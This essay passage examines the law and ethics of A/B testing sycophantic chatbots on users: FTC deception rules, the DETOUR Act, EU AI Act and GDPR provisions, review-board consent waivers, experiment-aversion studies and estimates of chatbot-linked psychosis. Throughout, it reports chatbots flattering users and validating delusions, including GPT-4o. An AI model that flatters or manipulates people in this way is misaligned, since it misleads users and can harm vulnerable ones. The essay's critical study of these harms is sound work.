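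A company that ran a deliberate exposure test on a chatbot would be easier to accuse of deception than Facebook was. If a company's terms describe constant efforts to improve, as OpenAI's do, a reasonable user would not expect it to give her a version it had made worse on purpose. In a flagged candidate test, the company fails to tell users about a concern that someone has already raised. According to EPIC, the FTC presumes that an omission is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer would need the information to evaluate the product. A warning that the new model flatters people seems to meet that standard, though the FTC has not decided such a case.

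To be unfair, a practice must instead cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Users can't avoid an experiment they don't know about. Substantial injury is harder to establish because, under long-standing FTC policy, emotional harm alone doesn't ordinarily make a practice unfair. Lost money and damaged health do count, and so can a small harm to a very large number of people. A sycophancy test might find that kind of harm, but usually only after the test has finished.

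The company would argue that the benefits outweigh the injury if the results lead it to withdraw a flattering model that millions of people use. This argument is strongest when the company had no safer way to get the results and had committed beforehand to acting on them.

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers, and how they make money from engagement. The orders gather information and do not accuse the companies of breaking the law. A month earlier, Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), by three former federal officials, had suggested asking companies whether they had A/B tested sycophantic against non-sycophantic behaviour to see how it affected growth, retention or paid subscriptions, and what they had found. A company that had run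 such tests and measured only revenue would find it hard to claim that it was trying to protect users.

### The DETOUR Act and the states

In 2019, US Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced the Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act, or DETOUR Act. The bill would have forbidden online services with more than 100 million authenticated users in any 30-day period to divide users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without each person's informed consent. Agreeing to a general contract or service agreement would not have counted as consent.

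The bill would also have required these companies to set up an independent review board with the power to approve, change or reject behavioural research on users. At least every 90 days, the companies would have had to tell users about any experiments meant to promote engagement that the users had been part of. The FTC would have enforced the law.

These terms would have covered a deliberate exposure test on a large chatbot. They might also have covered many routine tests, because the bill defined behavioural experiments broadly enough to include studies of people's observable actions, and clicking thumbs-up is one. Requiring individual consent for all these tests would be impractical. The bill would have been easier to defend if it had distinguished between tests by risk.

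Warner and Fischer reintroduced versions of the bill in 2021 and 2023. Each expired at the end of its Congress without becoming law, so none imposes duties on companies.

Some states have since passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell users in certain circumstances that they are talking to a machine. California's law adds protections for users the company knows to be minors, including reminders to take breaks, and lets people injured by a violation sue. An earlier draft of California's law would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging greater use, but legislators removed that provision.

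Neither law requires consent for experiments, but both limit what a company may do in one, because users in the experimental arm have the same legal protections as everyone else. A company couldn't, for example, switch off its suicide-prevention procedure for half its users to test the effect. Whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT counts as a companion is partly open to interpretation. California's definition depends on whether the system is capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over time, and the attachment some people formed to GPT-4o suggests that a general assistant can do both.

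Lawsuits may influence experiments more than these statutes do. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that GPT-4o's validating manner was a design defect. A few months earlier, a federal judge in Florida had allowed product liability claims over Character.AI's chatbot to go ahead. Neither case depends on whether the company needed consent for an A/B test. But plaintiffs could use records of a test that flagged a candidate model to show what the company knew and when, and a randomized comparison to help prove that the flattering model caused harm. A company lawyer might conclude that not measuring user welfare is safer. Courts could weaken that incentive by treating a failure to investigate a known risk as evidence of negligence.

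### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI, and the ban covers general chatbots. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the techniques are meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or do so in effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

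The ban applies only if all of these conditions are met, and most flattery meets only some. A chatbot that calls a mediocre poem wonderful may mislead the poet but is unlikely to do her significant harm. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, flattery affected how people intended to handle their conflicts, but those conflicts were fairly minor. A chatbot that praised the insight of someone with schizophrenia, and so persuaded him to stop his medication, would come much closer to violating the ban.

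The hardest word to apply in the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques is "purposefully". Training on ratings can make a model flatter people without any engineer intending it, and the European Commission accepts in its non-binding guidelines of February 2025 that systems can learn manipulative techniques this way. In a deliberate exposure test, it is harder for the company to deny purpose, because its engineers chose the flattery. The company would reply that they meant to measure harm, not cause it, but that defence is weak because the ban covers effects as well as aims.

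Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act before a system reaches the market or enters service, but the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A laboratory test with simulated users would fall within the exclusion. An A/B test on people using ChatGPT in Paris almost certainly wouldn't, because the experimental version would count either as part of a product already in service or as a prototype being tested in real-world conditions.

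The Act requires companies to get consent before testing some AI systems this way. Article 60 lets them test certain high-risk systems on people before putting those systems on the market. They must submit a plan to the authorities and get it approved, give extra protection to people who are vulnerable because of their age or disability, and normally finish within six months. Article 61 requires them to obtain informed consent after explaining the test's purpose, its conditions and any inconvenience it may cause. People can leave at any time without giving a reason and can ask the company to delete their personal data.

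These rules closely resemble the Belmont Report's requirements for research consent, but they don't apply to an ordinary chatbot. High-risk systems are those intended for specific sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who receives public benefits. A general assistant doesn't count as high-risk merely because people ask it about their marriages. Strangely, Article 60 requires a company to get informed consent before it tries an unreleased recruitment tool on job applicants, but the Act has no such requirement for giving lonely people a more flattering chatbot.

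The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers includes harmful manipulation among the risks to assess. This gives companies a reason to study sycophancy but doesn't set out a procedure for obtaining users' consent.

### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies more broadly, because nearly any A/B test uses personal data. The company has to record which version each user received and how she responded. It needs a lawful basis for doing this, and consent is only one of six. The company could instead claim that the processing is necessary to perform its contract with the user, or that it serves a legitimate interest that her own interests and rights don't override.

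The contract with the user is a weak legal basis for experiments. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advises that improving a service is not generally necessary to provide the service a user signed up for. Legitimate interests are a more natural choice. The company has a good case for a routine candidate test, since users benefit from tested software and lose little by taking part. Its case weakens as the suspected harm grows, and a covert deliberate exposure test would be difficult to justify. But regulators must weigh each case, so these conclusions are less definite than the funding condition in the Common Rule.

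When a company relies on legitimate interests, users also have a right to object on grounds relating to their particular situation. The company must then stop using their data for that purpose unless it can show compelling grounds that override their interests. A successful objection would in practice take a user out of the experiment, since the company can't run a useful test on someone without their data. No American law gives users in general an equivalent right.

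Users can object only to uses of their data that they know about. The GDPR requires companies to explain why they use people's data. European regulators have given "We may use your personal data for research purposes" as an example of wording that is too vague, because it doesn't tell people what kind of research. By that standard, a privacy policy that mentions only research and service improvement would leave European users poorly informed about a sycophancy test.

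The GDPR has stricter rules for health information, including information about mental health. A company that surveys users about depression will normally need their explicit consent, unless a narrower exception applies, such as the one for scientific research based on EU or national law. The company can explain the survey without describing the models, so asking for consent need not reveal which version a user has. But in a covert test, the request may be the first users hear of anyone studying their wellbeing.

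## Whether testing a model on some users is worse than releasing it to all

A chatbot company in the United States can usually replace its model for every user overnight, without a trial and without asking anyone. If that is acceptable, it seems odd to object when the company first tests the same model on one user in a hundred. Michelle Meyer, the bioethicist who defended Facebook's experiment in *Nature*, based her general case for A/B tests on this reasoning. Her case is strong for ordinary product tests, but much weaker when the company already suspects the model of flattering people.

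### The A/B illusion

In the 2015 law review article *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, Meyer argues that people wrongly find it more suspicious when a company randomly gives people one of two versions than when it gives everyone one of them untested. She calls this mistake the A/B illusion. Most changes that businesses, doctors and officials make never go through a safety trial, and no regulator could demand one for each. Anyone who makes such a change takes a risk with other people's welfare, and a randomized test at least shows how it turned out. Meyer thinks running such a test is sometimes a moral duty.

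For a chatbot company, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The company may release either version, A or B, to all its users without testing it.
2. In a test, each user gets A or B, so nobody gets anything that the company may not give them anyway.
3. A test exposes fewer people to the new version than a full release does, and it yields knowledge that can protect everyone else.
4. So a test is at least as acceptable as an untested release, unless testing adds some wrong of its own.

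A case described by Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, shows the argument's appeal. Pearson Education randomly gave schools one of three versions of its teaching software. Two showed students encouraging messages as they worked, and one showed none. Critics condemned the experiment, though apparently nobody had complained when the software offered no encouragement to anyone. Students who saw no messages attempted more problems, so Pearson might have made its software worse by following its instincts and encouraging everyone. (Attempting more problems isn't the same as learning more, so even this test may have measured the wrong thing.)

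The conclusion only compares testing a model on some users with releasing it to all. In a passage that Collins reprints with approval in *Please experiment on us*, Meyer and Chabris say that low-risk tests deserve applause as long as we "permit those in power to make unilateral choices that affect us". Someone who thinks companies shouldn't be free to release untested models can agree that testing is better and still object to both.

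The claim about exposure also needs checking, because a test that misses the problem only adds to the harm. Suppose that a harmful model would stay in use for L weeks after a full release before the company withdrew it. A test would give it to a share f of the N users for T weeks, with a probability d of revealing the harm and stopping the release. Without a test, total exposure is N × L user-weeks. With a test, it is on average

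f × N × T + (1 − d) × N × L,

which is smaller whenever f × T is less than d × L. Take 500 million users, a four-week test on 1 percent of them, and a harmful model that would last one week after release. An untested release then causes 500 million user-weeks of exposure. A test with an even chance of catching the harm brings this down to 270 million, and any chance above 4 percent makes the test worthwhile. But if the company measures only approval, the test may have no chance of catching the harm, and exposure rises to 520 million. The test does more damage still if users' enthusiasm persuades the company to release a model that it would otherwise have held back, as may have happened with GPT-4o in April 2025.

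### Applying the argument to the three kinds of test

The argument supports a routine test of a candidate model on some users, because the company would otherwise release the model to everyone. Kohavi and colleagues describe a similar category in medicine, where there is a push for simple trials of small changes to usual care that some hospitals have already made, or would make anyway without ethics approval.

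Whether a company should test a suspect model on some users depends partly on what it would otherwise do. If it would otherwise release the model to everyone, users are better off with a test that can detect the suspected harm. But a company can usually keep its current model in use while engineers study or repair the new one. No users would then get the suspect model, so the company can't defend the test by saying that a full release would have been worse.

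The company might reply that competition would have forced it to release the model. If that is true, an engineer who can't stop the launch has a good reason to press for a test. But competition doesn't excuse the company, which decides whether to launch. A man determined to drive home drunk should at least drive slowly, but that doesn't make his driving acceptable.

Holding a model back can also hurt people. Suppose the new model responds much better to users in a suicidal crisis, but testers find it too flattering about business plans. Keeping the old model would protect would-be entrepreneurs but leave people in crisis with worse responses. If engineers can't separate the improvement from the flattery, a small test that measures both effects may be the company's best choice.

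The argument fails for a deliberate exposure test because its first premise is false. A company isn't permitted to give everyone a model that it deliberately made worse for them, so it can't say that users in the test are getting only what it could have given them anyway. Testing on a few people reduces the total harm, but it doesn't make the exposure permissible. The argument would apply if everyone already had the more sycophantic model and the company tested a less sycophantic one against it.

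Meyer and Chabris overlook this limit when they defend OkCupid. They note that the site launched with a matching algorithm that nobody had shown to work, and they praise its later experiment as low-risk. But OkCupid hoped the algorithm would help people. It had no such hope when it told badly matched people that they were a 90 percent match, and it could hardly have defended doing that to all its users.

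### Equipoise: whose uncertainty counts?

Doctors who run randomized trials face a similar difficulty. If a doctor believes that one treatment is better, she seems to betray the patients who get the other. The usual answer is equipoise, which means real uncertainty about which treatment is better for the patients in the trial. Given that uncertainty, patients assigned by chance don't give up a treatment known to be better.

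Individual doctors nearly always lean one way or the other. In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman therefore argued that equipoise should depend on the expert community as a whole, so a trial can be ethical while informed clinicians disagree, even if each has a favourite. Researchers can check whether such disagreement exists. *Is equipoise a useful concept to justify randomised controlled trials* describes a survey that asked 75 clinicians in Pakistan whether they would prefer to add a talking therapy to the usual treatment for young people at risk of self-harm. Of these, 35 were involved in a trial of the therapy and 40 were not.

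Suppose users prefer a new chatbot that safety staff distrust. The users' preference can't offset the staff's concern and leave the company in equipoise, because users might prefer the chatbot for the same flattery that worries the staff.

Users have the final say on matters of taste. Meyer and colleagues mention the trial that compared removing the whole breast with removing only the tumour. Even where experts couldn't say which operation was more effective, a woman might reasonably care which one she had. Whether a chatbot should be brief or chatty is a similar choice, though much less serious. But a user often can't tell from a conversation whether her plan deserved the praise it got. Staff who have read thousands of conversations, and who know what engineers rewarded in training, can judge that better.

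Most ideas that engineers think promising fail in A/B tests, and safety staff may be no better at predicting what a model will do. A company can reasonably claim equipoise if informed employees read the same replies and disagree about whether the new model is good for people. The claim is unjustified if the model's supporters can cite only thumbs-up ratings, because those aren't a reason to think that users will fare better.

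The company could find out by copying the Pakistani survey. Before anyone sees the A/B results, it could ask employees in an anonymous survey which model they would want a friend to use for advice about a divorce. The survey should include people who have no part in the launch, since those who built the model want it to succeed.

In medicine, equipoise makes it fair to invite patients into a trial, but doctors normally still need their consent. Vogt, Heck and colleagues note in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* that review boards customarily waive consent for low-risk trials of everyday care when asking everyone would make the trial impracticable. In those cases, an independent board has at least judged the risk. Equipoise can also disappear during a trial. If evidence of harm builds up in one arm, a company that began in honest doubt can no longer use that doubt to justify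 continuing.

Cheng and colleagues found that flattery made people less willing to repair a relationship. Given that result, it would be hard for a company planning a deliberate exposure test to claim equipoise about a model that flatters people who ask for relationship advice, even if the company says, perhaps sincerely, that it doesn't know whether flattery comforts people more than it hurts them.

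### What people object to

Meyer argues, in part, that people object to tests of things they would accept without a test. Meyer and colleagues examined this claim in 16 online studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, 413 people read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some read that he printed the precautions on every doctor's badge, some that he put them on posters, and some that he randomly assigned patients to one method or the other. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), participants rated the badges 3.93 on average, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

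The researchers found a smaller effect in six of seven other scenarios, including scenarios about genetic testing, self-driving cars and retirement plans. The exception was basic income. Doctors and nurses disliked experiments about as much as the public did.

The reasons people gave were inconsistent. In four studies whose comments the researchers classified, 18 percent of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1 percent of those who read about an untested policy made that complaint, although nobody had asked for consent there either. About a quarter of those who read about an experiment objected to experimentation itself, for example by saying that it treated people like guinea pigs. Of all participants in the four studies, 9.5 percent thought that experts already knew, or should know, what worked.

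Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019), in *Critical Condition*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from six studies of corporate experiments. People accepted an experiment whenever they accepted every policy in it, even if the experiment involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. They rejected experiments that included a policy they found unacceptable, though less strongly than they rejected the policy itself. For example, Uri Simonsohn says in Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?* that people don't mind if an employer tests paying staff to go to the gym, but object if it tests fining those who don't go, because they dislike the fine.

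The same three researchers argued in *Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) that their rivals had made a statistical mistake. If 30 percent of people can't eat dairy and a different 30 percent can't eat peanuts, 30 percent will object to a dessert with dairy and 30 percent to one with peanuts. But 60 percent will object to being given one of the two at random, even though none of them objects to randomness itself. Each person's opinion of the experiment should therefore be compared with their opinion of the policy they like less.

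Participants in the original studies each rated only one decision, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate how individuals would compare the decisions by pairing ratings from different people. Across seven scenarios, the average rating was 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the less popular policies, which shows no sign of aversion to experiments. The original percentages fit their explanation. For retirement plans, 19.4 percent of people objected to each policy and 36.8 percent to the experiment, slightly less than the sum of the two. Objections to the experiment did not exceed that sum by more than a fraction of a percentage point in any of the seven scenarios.

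Participants still showed aversion in the hospital scenario and in one about blood pressure drugs. Dietvorst and colleagues thought the descriptions had caused it. For example, the hospital director in the experimental version, unlike in the others, knew of two potentially life-saving reminders and withheld one from each patient for no stated reason.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment, so they did not have to pair ratings from different people. The table gives the average ratings and the share of people who ranked the experiment best or worst of the three options.

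| Scenario | Each person's less-liked policy | Experiment | Ranked experiment best | Ranked experiment worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% | 46% |
| Blood pressure drugs | 3.86 | 3.47 | 59% | 37% |
| Genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 34% | 49% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 42% | 31% |

In four of the five scenarios, people rated the experiment below even the policy they liked less. This is good evidence that some people really are averse to experiments. But only 24 percent of participants called the experiment inappropriate while objecting to neither policy, and in the drug scenario most people ranked the experiment best. Opinion is therefore more divided than the average ratings show.

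Vogt and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, between 28 and 57 percent rated the experiment below both alternatives, while 6 to 35 percent rated it above both. They found little or no average aversion to trials of COVID-19 drugs and vaccines. One possible reason is that everyone knew doctors didn't yet know what worked. If so, a chatbot company might face less hostility if it admitted that it doesn't know whether its new model is better.

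Mažar, Elbaek and Mitkidis continued the dispute in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (2023). They reproduced the effect when they repeated an original study exactly, but generally not in six studies with altered scenarios, according to *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023). Bas and colleagues object that the six studies changed too many things at once to show why the results differed. Experiment aversion seems to be real in some settings and sensitive to how researchers describe them. ODISSEI, a Dutch social science data organisation, adds in *policy experimentation aversion* that neither of the two rival studies from 2019 used a representative sample.

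### What public attitudes can settle

Both groups of researchers would expect people to object to a test that deliberately exposes users to a manipulative or sycophantic model. Mislavsky and colleagues found that people reject experiments that contain an unacceptable policy, and Meyer and colleagues defend only experiments whose policies are unobjectionable. Their dispute matters more for routine tests. None of the scenarios in their studies involved a chatbot that flatters its users, and people's answers about one would probably depend on whether researchers described it as "warmer" or as telling people they are right when they are wrong.

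Surveys can help a company predict a backlash and find out what its users expect, but they can't show that a test is ethical. Many people might approve of a dangerous experiment because they underestimate the danger, or condemn a harmless one because the word "experiment" frightens them.

Surveys also can't show which half of an inconsistent opinion is mistaken. Someone who demands consent for a test, but not for an untested release, could become consistent by dropping the demand or by extending it to releases. The inconsistency alone therefore doesn't justify a company testing without consent. Meyer and colleagues favour more testing, but they accept that it is often "perfectly reasonable" to insist on consent before anyone imposes an untested policy.

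People also judge differently when they imagine themselves in the experiment. *Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials* reports a public survey about trials in which researchers ask for consent only after assigning people to groups. Most respondents found such trials ethically acceptable, but respondents were less comfortable in more emotionally charged situations. The trials tested a common food supplement, and people might be even less comfortable with testing a chatbot that advises them on a divorce.

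### Objections to the test and objections to the product

Critics of company experiments object to secrecy, unequal power, profit and the use of people as instruments. Meyer's argument would fail if any of these made a test worse than an untested release. One way to check is to ask whether each objection would still apply if the company released the same model to everyone without a test.

**Secrecy** is still a partial objection to testing, because a covert test attracts less public scrutiny than a bad release. When everyone gets the same flattering model, people can compare their experiences and journalists can investigate. A user in a small test is much less likely to find others who noticed the same thing. OpenAI realised within days of its full release in April 2025 that something was wrong, although the earlier A/B test hadn't stopped the launch. The objection is only partial because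 companies routinely change their products without explaining how, and a user may know no more about an unannounced release than about a test.

This is an objection to hiding the test, so a company can answer it by announcing the test without revealing who has which version. Simonsohn advises companies to tell users about their tests, because he thinks people won't mind if the versions are harmless. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends more caution when researchers test deceptive or manipulative messages. It suggests that they use a website they control, where they can ask for consent or debrief people afterwards.

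**Unequal power** exists even without a test, because the company still chooses the model. Meyer told Nautilus, in *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, that she would rather rely on evidence than on the "intuitions of people who happen to become CEO of a company". An executive who must look at the results has less freedom to act on a hunch. But a test can give a company new power over its users by showing which kinds of praise keep them coming back. If only the company knows this, the test may leave users worse off than if it had not been run. Publishing the results would let outsiders study the technique, warn people about it and press the company to stop using it.

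**Profit** motivates product releases as well as experiments. It becomes an objection to a test when it determines what the company measures and what it does with the results. If a company finds that flattery increases both subscriptions and loneliness, and keeps the flattering model for the subscriptions, the users in the test bore a risk for knowledge that the company then used against people like them. Meyer counts knowledge as a benefit, which is reasonable only if the company will use it for users' good.

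**Using people as instruments** is the objection that best separates the three kinds of test. The idea comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that one must never treat people merely as means to an end. A company running a routine test uses people to learn something, but it also gives each of them a version it believes is good for them. In a flagged test, it has less confidence that the version is good for them, and if it could have kept the old model, it is partly using people to settle an internal disagreement.

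In a deliberate exposure test, the company gives some users a flattering model, and therefore worse advice, only because it wants to see how the model affects them. Later users may benefit, but that doesn't justify secretly sacrificing the first group, just as the prospect of a cure doesn't justify giving patients a harmful drug without telling them. If the users knew the risk and freely agreed to take it, they would share in the purpose of the study, and the objection would be much weaker.

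The same objection applies to some products that nobody tests. A company that gives everyone a flattering model because flattery sells subscriptions uses its customers in much the same way, and on a far larger scale. Avoiding experiments wouldn't make that acceptable, and the company would have less evidence of the harm.

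## How an ethics board would weigh the risks to users

Suppose a company asks an institutional review board to approve a deliberate exposure test. For four weeks, half the users in the test would get the company's ordinary chatbot, and the other half would get a version that engineers had made more sycophantic. The company would compare thumbs-up ratings, survey everyone afterwards, and count the users whose conversations showed signs of a mental health crisis. It would not ask the users for permission, because it thinks a warning would spoil the results.

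If the Common Rule applied, or the company had chosen to follow it, the board could waive informed consent only after finding and recording that the study met five conditions. If the study failed any of them, the researchers could still run it with participants' consent, provided the board judged the risks reasonable given the expected benefits to participants and to science.

### Could the company skip consent?

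A board can waive consent only for research that poses no more than minimal risk. The company's best argument is that the test exposes people to little they wouldn't already encounter, since flattering chatbots are part of daily life. But by that reasoning, researchers could call more harm minimal as the chatbots on sale got worse. HHS's text of the rule defines minimal risk by reference to harms "ordinarily encountered in daily life", without specifying whether a suspect product counts as ordinary.

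It makes more sense to compare the sycophantic version with the chatbot each user would otherwise have had. Meyer similarly argued, about Facebook's research, that what matters ethically is the risk a study adds, whether or not anyone calls it an experiment. Making an already flattering chatbot less flattering for half its users adds little risk, but making it more flattering adds the risk the company wants to measure, so the board can hardly certify beforehand that this risk is minimal. It might do so for a short conversation about a poem, but not for four weeks of conversation about anything.

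The company must also show that it "could not practicably" do the research without the waiver. It will argue that users who know about the flattery will discount it. That is a reason not to tell people everything, but the company could still recruit an opt-in panel or ask people to agree beforehand to some deception. It might reply that volunteers differ from ordinary users. They do, so whether the company meets this condition is arguable. But the reply is weak if the company mainly wants to know whether flattery can harm people, because Cheng and colleagues studied that with participants who had consented.

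The condition about identifiable data is easier to meet. Researchers may use identifiable private information only if they can't practicably do the study without it. A chat about a marriage is private, and it often contains enough detail to identify the writer. Engineers can replace account names with random codes and give analysts only scores, such as whether software flagged a conversation. Someone has to keep the key that matches codes to accounts, because nobody can help a user in crisis without knowing who she is. A board would probably accept this if a separate safety team held the key.

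A waiver of consent must not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare, so the board has to ask what a user loses by not being asked. She loses almost nothing in a test of two button colours, but in a sycophancy test she loses the chance to refuse and the chance to get a second opinion before acting on the chatbot's praise. The sycophancy test therefore fails this condition, because the waiver would take away her best protection against the harm under study.

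Finally, researchers must give participants further relevant information afterwards when appropriate. The company could do this easily, since it can message every account. The psychologist Miguel Roig, quoted in Relias Media's *Firestorm erupts over Facebook study’s social media manipulation*, suggested that researchers who can't suitably ask for consent should debrief people instead. Under the Common Rule, however, researchers who debrief people must still meet all the other conditions.

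Ordinary product tests do better, assuming that they count as research at all.

| Condition | Routine candidate test | Flagged candidate test | Deliberate exposure test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Usually passes | Depends on the concern | Fails, unless the exposure is short and the stakes are low |
| Impracticable without a waiver | Passes | Arguable | Arguable, but weak |
| Identifiable data only where necessary | Passes with coded data | Passes with coded data | Passes with coded data |
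| No adverse effect on rights and welfare | Usually passes | Fails if a warning would help users protect themselves | Fails |
| Information afterwards | Seldom needed | Passes if the company tells users | Passes if the company debriefs users |

The company could instead ask the board to let it tell people about the experiment but conceal its purpose. The rule treats leaving out a required part of consent as an "alteration", which has to meet the same five conditions, including minimal risk. A consent form that described the purpose truthfully but broadly might not need an alteration, if the board thought it told people enough.

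### The exemption for brief, harmless studies

A study that qualifies for the exemption for benign behavioural interventions needs no waiver. A committee that advises the US health secretary has explained how it would apply this exemption (HHS, 2017). Its recommendations are not binding, but the examples are helpful.

A covert test can't qualify because participants must agree beforehand. In the committee's view, a study in which researchers changed the timing of a pedestrian signal and filmed how people crossed the road couldn't qualify either, unless the pedestrians had agreed to it. The agreement can be simpler than formal consent. For people doing a computer task, knowing that researchers will collect data from it may be enough.

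The intervention must also be brief, which the committee takes to mean a few minutes to a few hours on a single day. Playing music to nursing home patients every night for two weeks is harmless but takes too long to qualify. Researchers may collect data for longer, so an hour's conversation with a flattering chatbot could meet the time limit even if they surveyed participants a month later.

To be exempt, the study would still have to be harmless. In another of the committee's examples, students use a simulated dating app, and the researchers arrange for everyone to be rejected. The students have agreed to be misled, but the study isn't exempt, because many would feel ashamed or humiliated, perhaps even more so when they learned the truth. Someone might feel much the same if she found out that a chatbot praised her novel because it was instructed to. A board could exempt a short study of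 flattery about holiday plans, but it should be warier of one about people's talents or marriages.

### The evidence on severe harm

To decide whether the risk is minimal, a board would need to know how often chatbots contribute to severe harm, which the evidence doesn't show. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that linked at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations the year before.

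These cases show what kinds of harm a board should worry about, but not how often they happen or whether the chatbot caused them. Reporters can count only the cases they hear about. And ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so it will be talking to many people who would have had a crisis anyway.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07 percent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07 percent is 560,000 people and 0.15 percent is 1.2 million. Some people belong to more than one of these groups.

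These are software flags, not diagnoses. OpenAI compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If a test wrongly flagged one healthy person in 1,000, it would still flag about ten healthy people for every sick one. The company also warns that its later figures may not be comparable with these, because it keeps changing its methods. Even perfect flags wouldn't show how many of these people ChatGPT had harmed, since people who already have psychosis use chatbots too.

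Some mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk. They pointed to people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5 to 15 percent of the population. This is compatible with OpenAI's estimate, which covers only people who show signs of psychosis in a particular week, but it suggests that many more people might be vulnerable to a chatbot that agrees with them.

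Hospital records provide better diagnoses but cover fewer people. Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026) describes a study at Vanderbilt University Medical Center of 73 patients whose records mentioned AI. In 28 of them, talking to a chatbot had made matters worse and the patient had trouble telling what was real. Those 28 were 0.013 percent of everyone who had received psychiatric care there, and about 61 percent of them had psychotic symptoms for the first time. Yet the researchers judged that the chatbot had set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases and had reinforced already distorted ideas in 18.

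The 0.013 percent figure is probably too low, because doctors don't always ask about chatbots or write down the answer. Almost 86 percent of the documented interactions came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but far more people were using chatbots by then.

BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?* describes a Danish study of nearly 54,000 patients' records, in which prolonged chatbot use appeared to consolidate delusions in some patients. The article also emphasizes that chatbots had relieved loneliness in only 32 of the 54,000, which is misleading because the total includes everyone whose records didn't mention chatbots. It cites the psychiatric researcher Hamilton Morrin, who wrote that experts disagree about whether chatbots can cause psychosis in people with no existing vulnerability.

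Futurism's *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens* reports that researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto analysed about 1.5 million chats with Claude and found severe potential for "reality distortion" in one in 1,300. The researchers measured only this potential and didn't confirm any harm, although Futurism writes that the chats "led to" distortion. Users tended to rate potentially disempowering chats more favourably, so thumbs-up ratings wouldn't reveal the danger.

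In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) blames much of this uncertainty on the companies' secrecy. A randomized test would be the most direct way to find out what effects chatbots have, so a board might be tempted to approve one.

### How many people a test would harm

Suppose that the more sycophantic version raised the share of users flagged for possible psychosis or mania by a fifth, from 0.07 to 0.084 percent. This increase is hypothetical, and the real one could be larger, smaller or zero. By the usual rule for sample sizes, each arm would need

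16 × 0.0007 × 0.9993 / 0.00014² ≈ 570,000 users.

About 400 people would be flagged in the arm with the ordinary chatbot, and the company would expect about 480 in the other arm. The test would therefore add about 80 flagged users, and the company would need them to detect the effect.

The general result comes from multiplying the number of users in the sycophantic arm by the added risk to each:

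extra cases = [16 × p(1 − p) / difference²] × difference = 16 × p(1 − p) / difference,

where p is the ordinary rate. If the effect is half as large, each user runs half the added risk, but the company needs four times as many users, so it harms twice as many people before it can detect the effect.

For rare outcomes, 1 − p is almost 1. If the sycophantic version raises the rate by a fraction r, the difference is r × p, and the formula becomes roughly 16/r. The ordinary rate drops out. An increase of a fifth costs about 80 extra cases whether the outcome affects one person in 1,000 or one in 100,000, although the rarer outcome requires a much larger test. An increase of a tenth costs about 160. (These figures use the variance at the ordinary rate. Averaging the variances of the two arms gives about 630,000 users per arm and 88 extra cases.)

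Imperfect flags make this worse. Suppose half the flags are mistakes, and the chatbot's flattery doesn't change the number of mistakes. If real cases rise by a fifth, flags rise by only a tenth. To detect that, the company would need about 2.3 million users per arm, and would expect about 160 extra real cases. The flags could also overstate the harm if the sycophantic version prolongs conversations, because the software would get more chances to flag someone who is no more ill than before.

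For any one user in this example, the added risk is only about one in 7,000, but the stakes for the public are much higher. If all of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users had the more sycophantic version, the same increase would add at least 126,000 flagged users every week. Compared with that, 80 more flagged users may seem acceptable in an experiment that could detect the problem.

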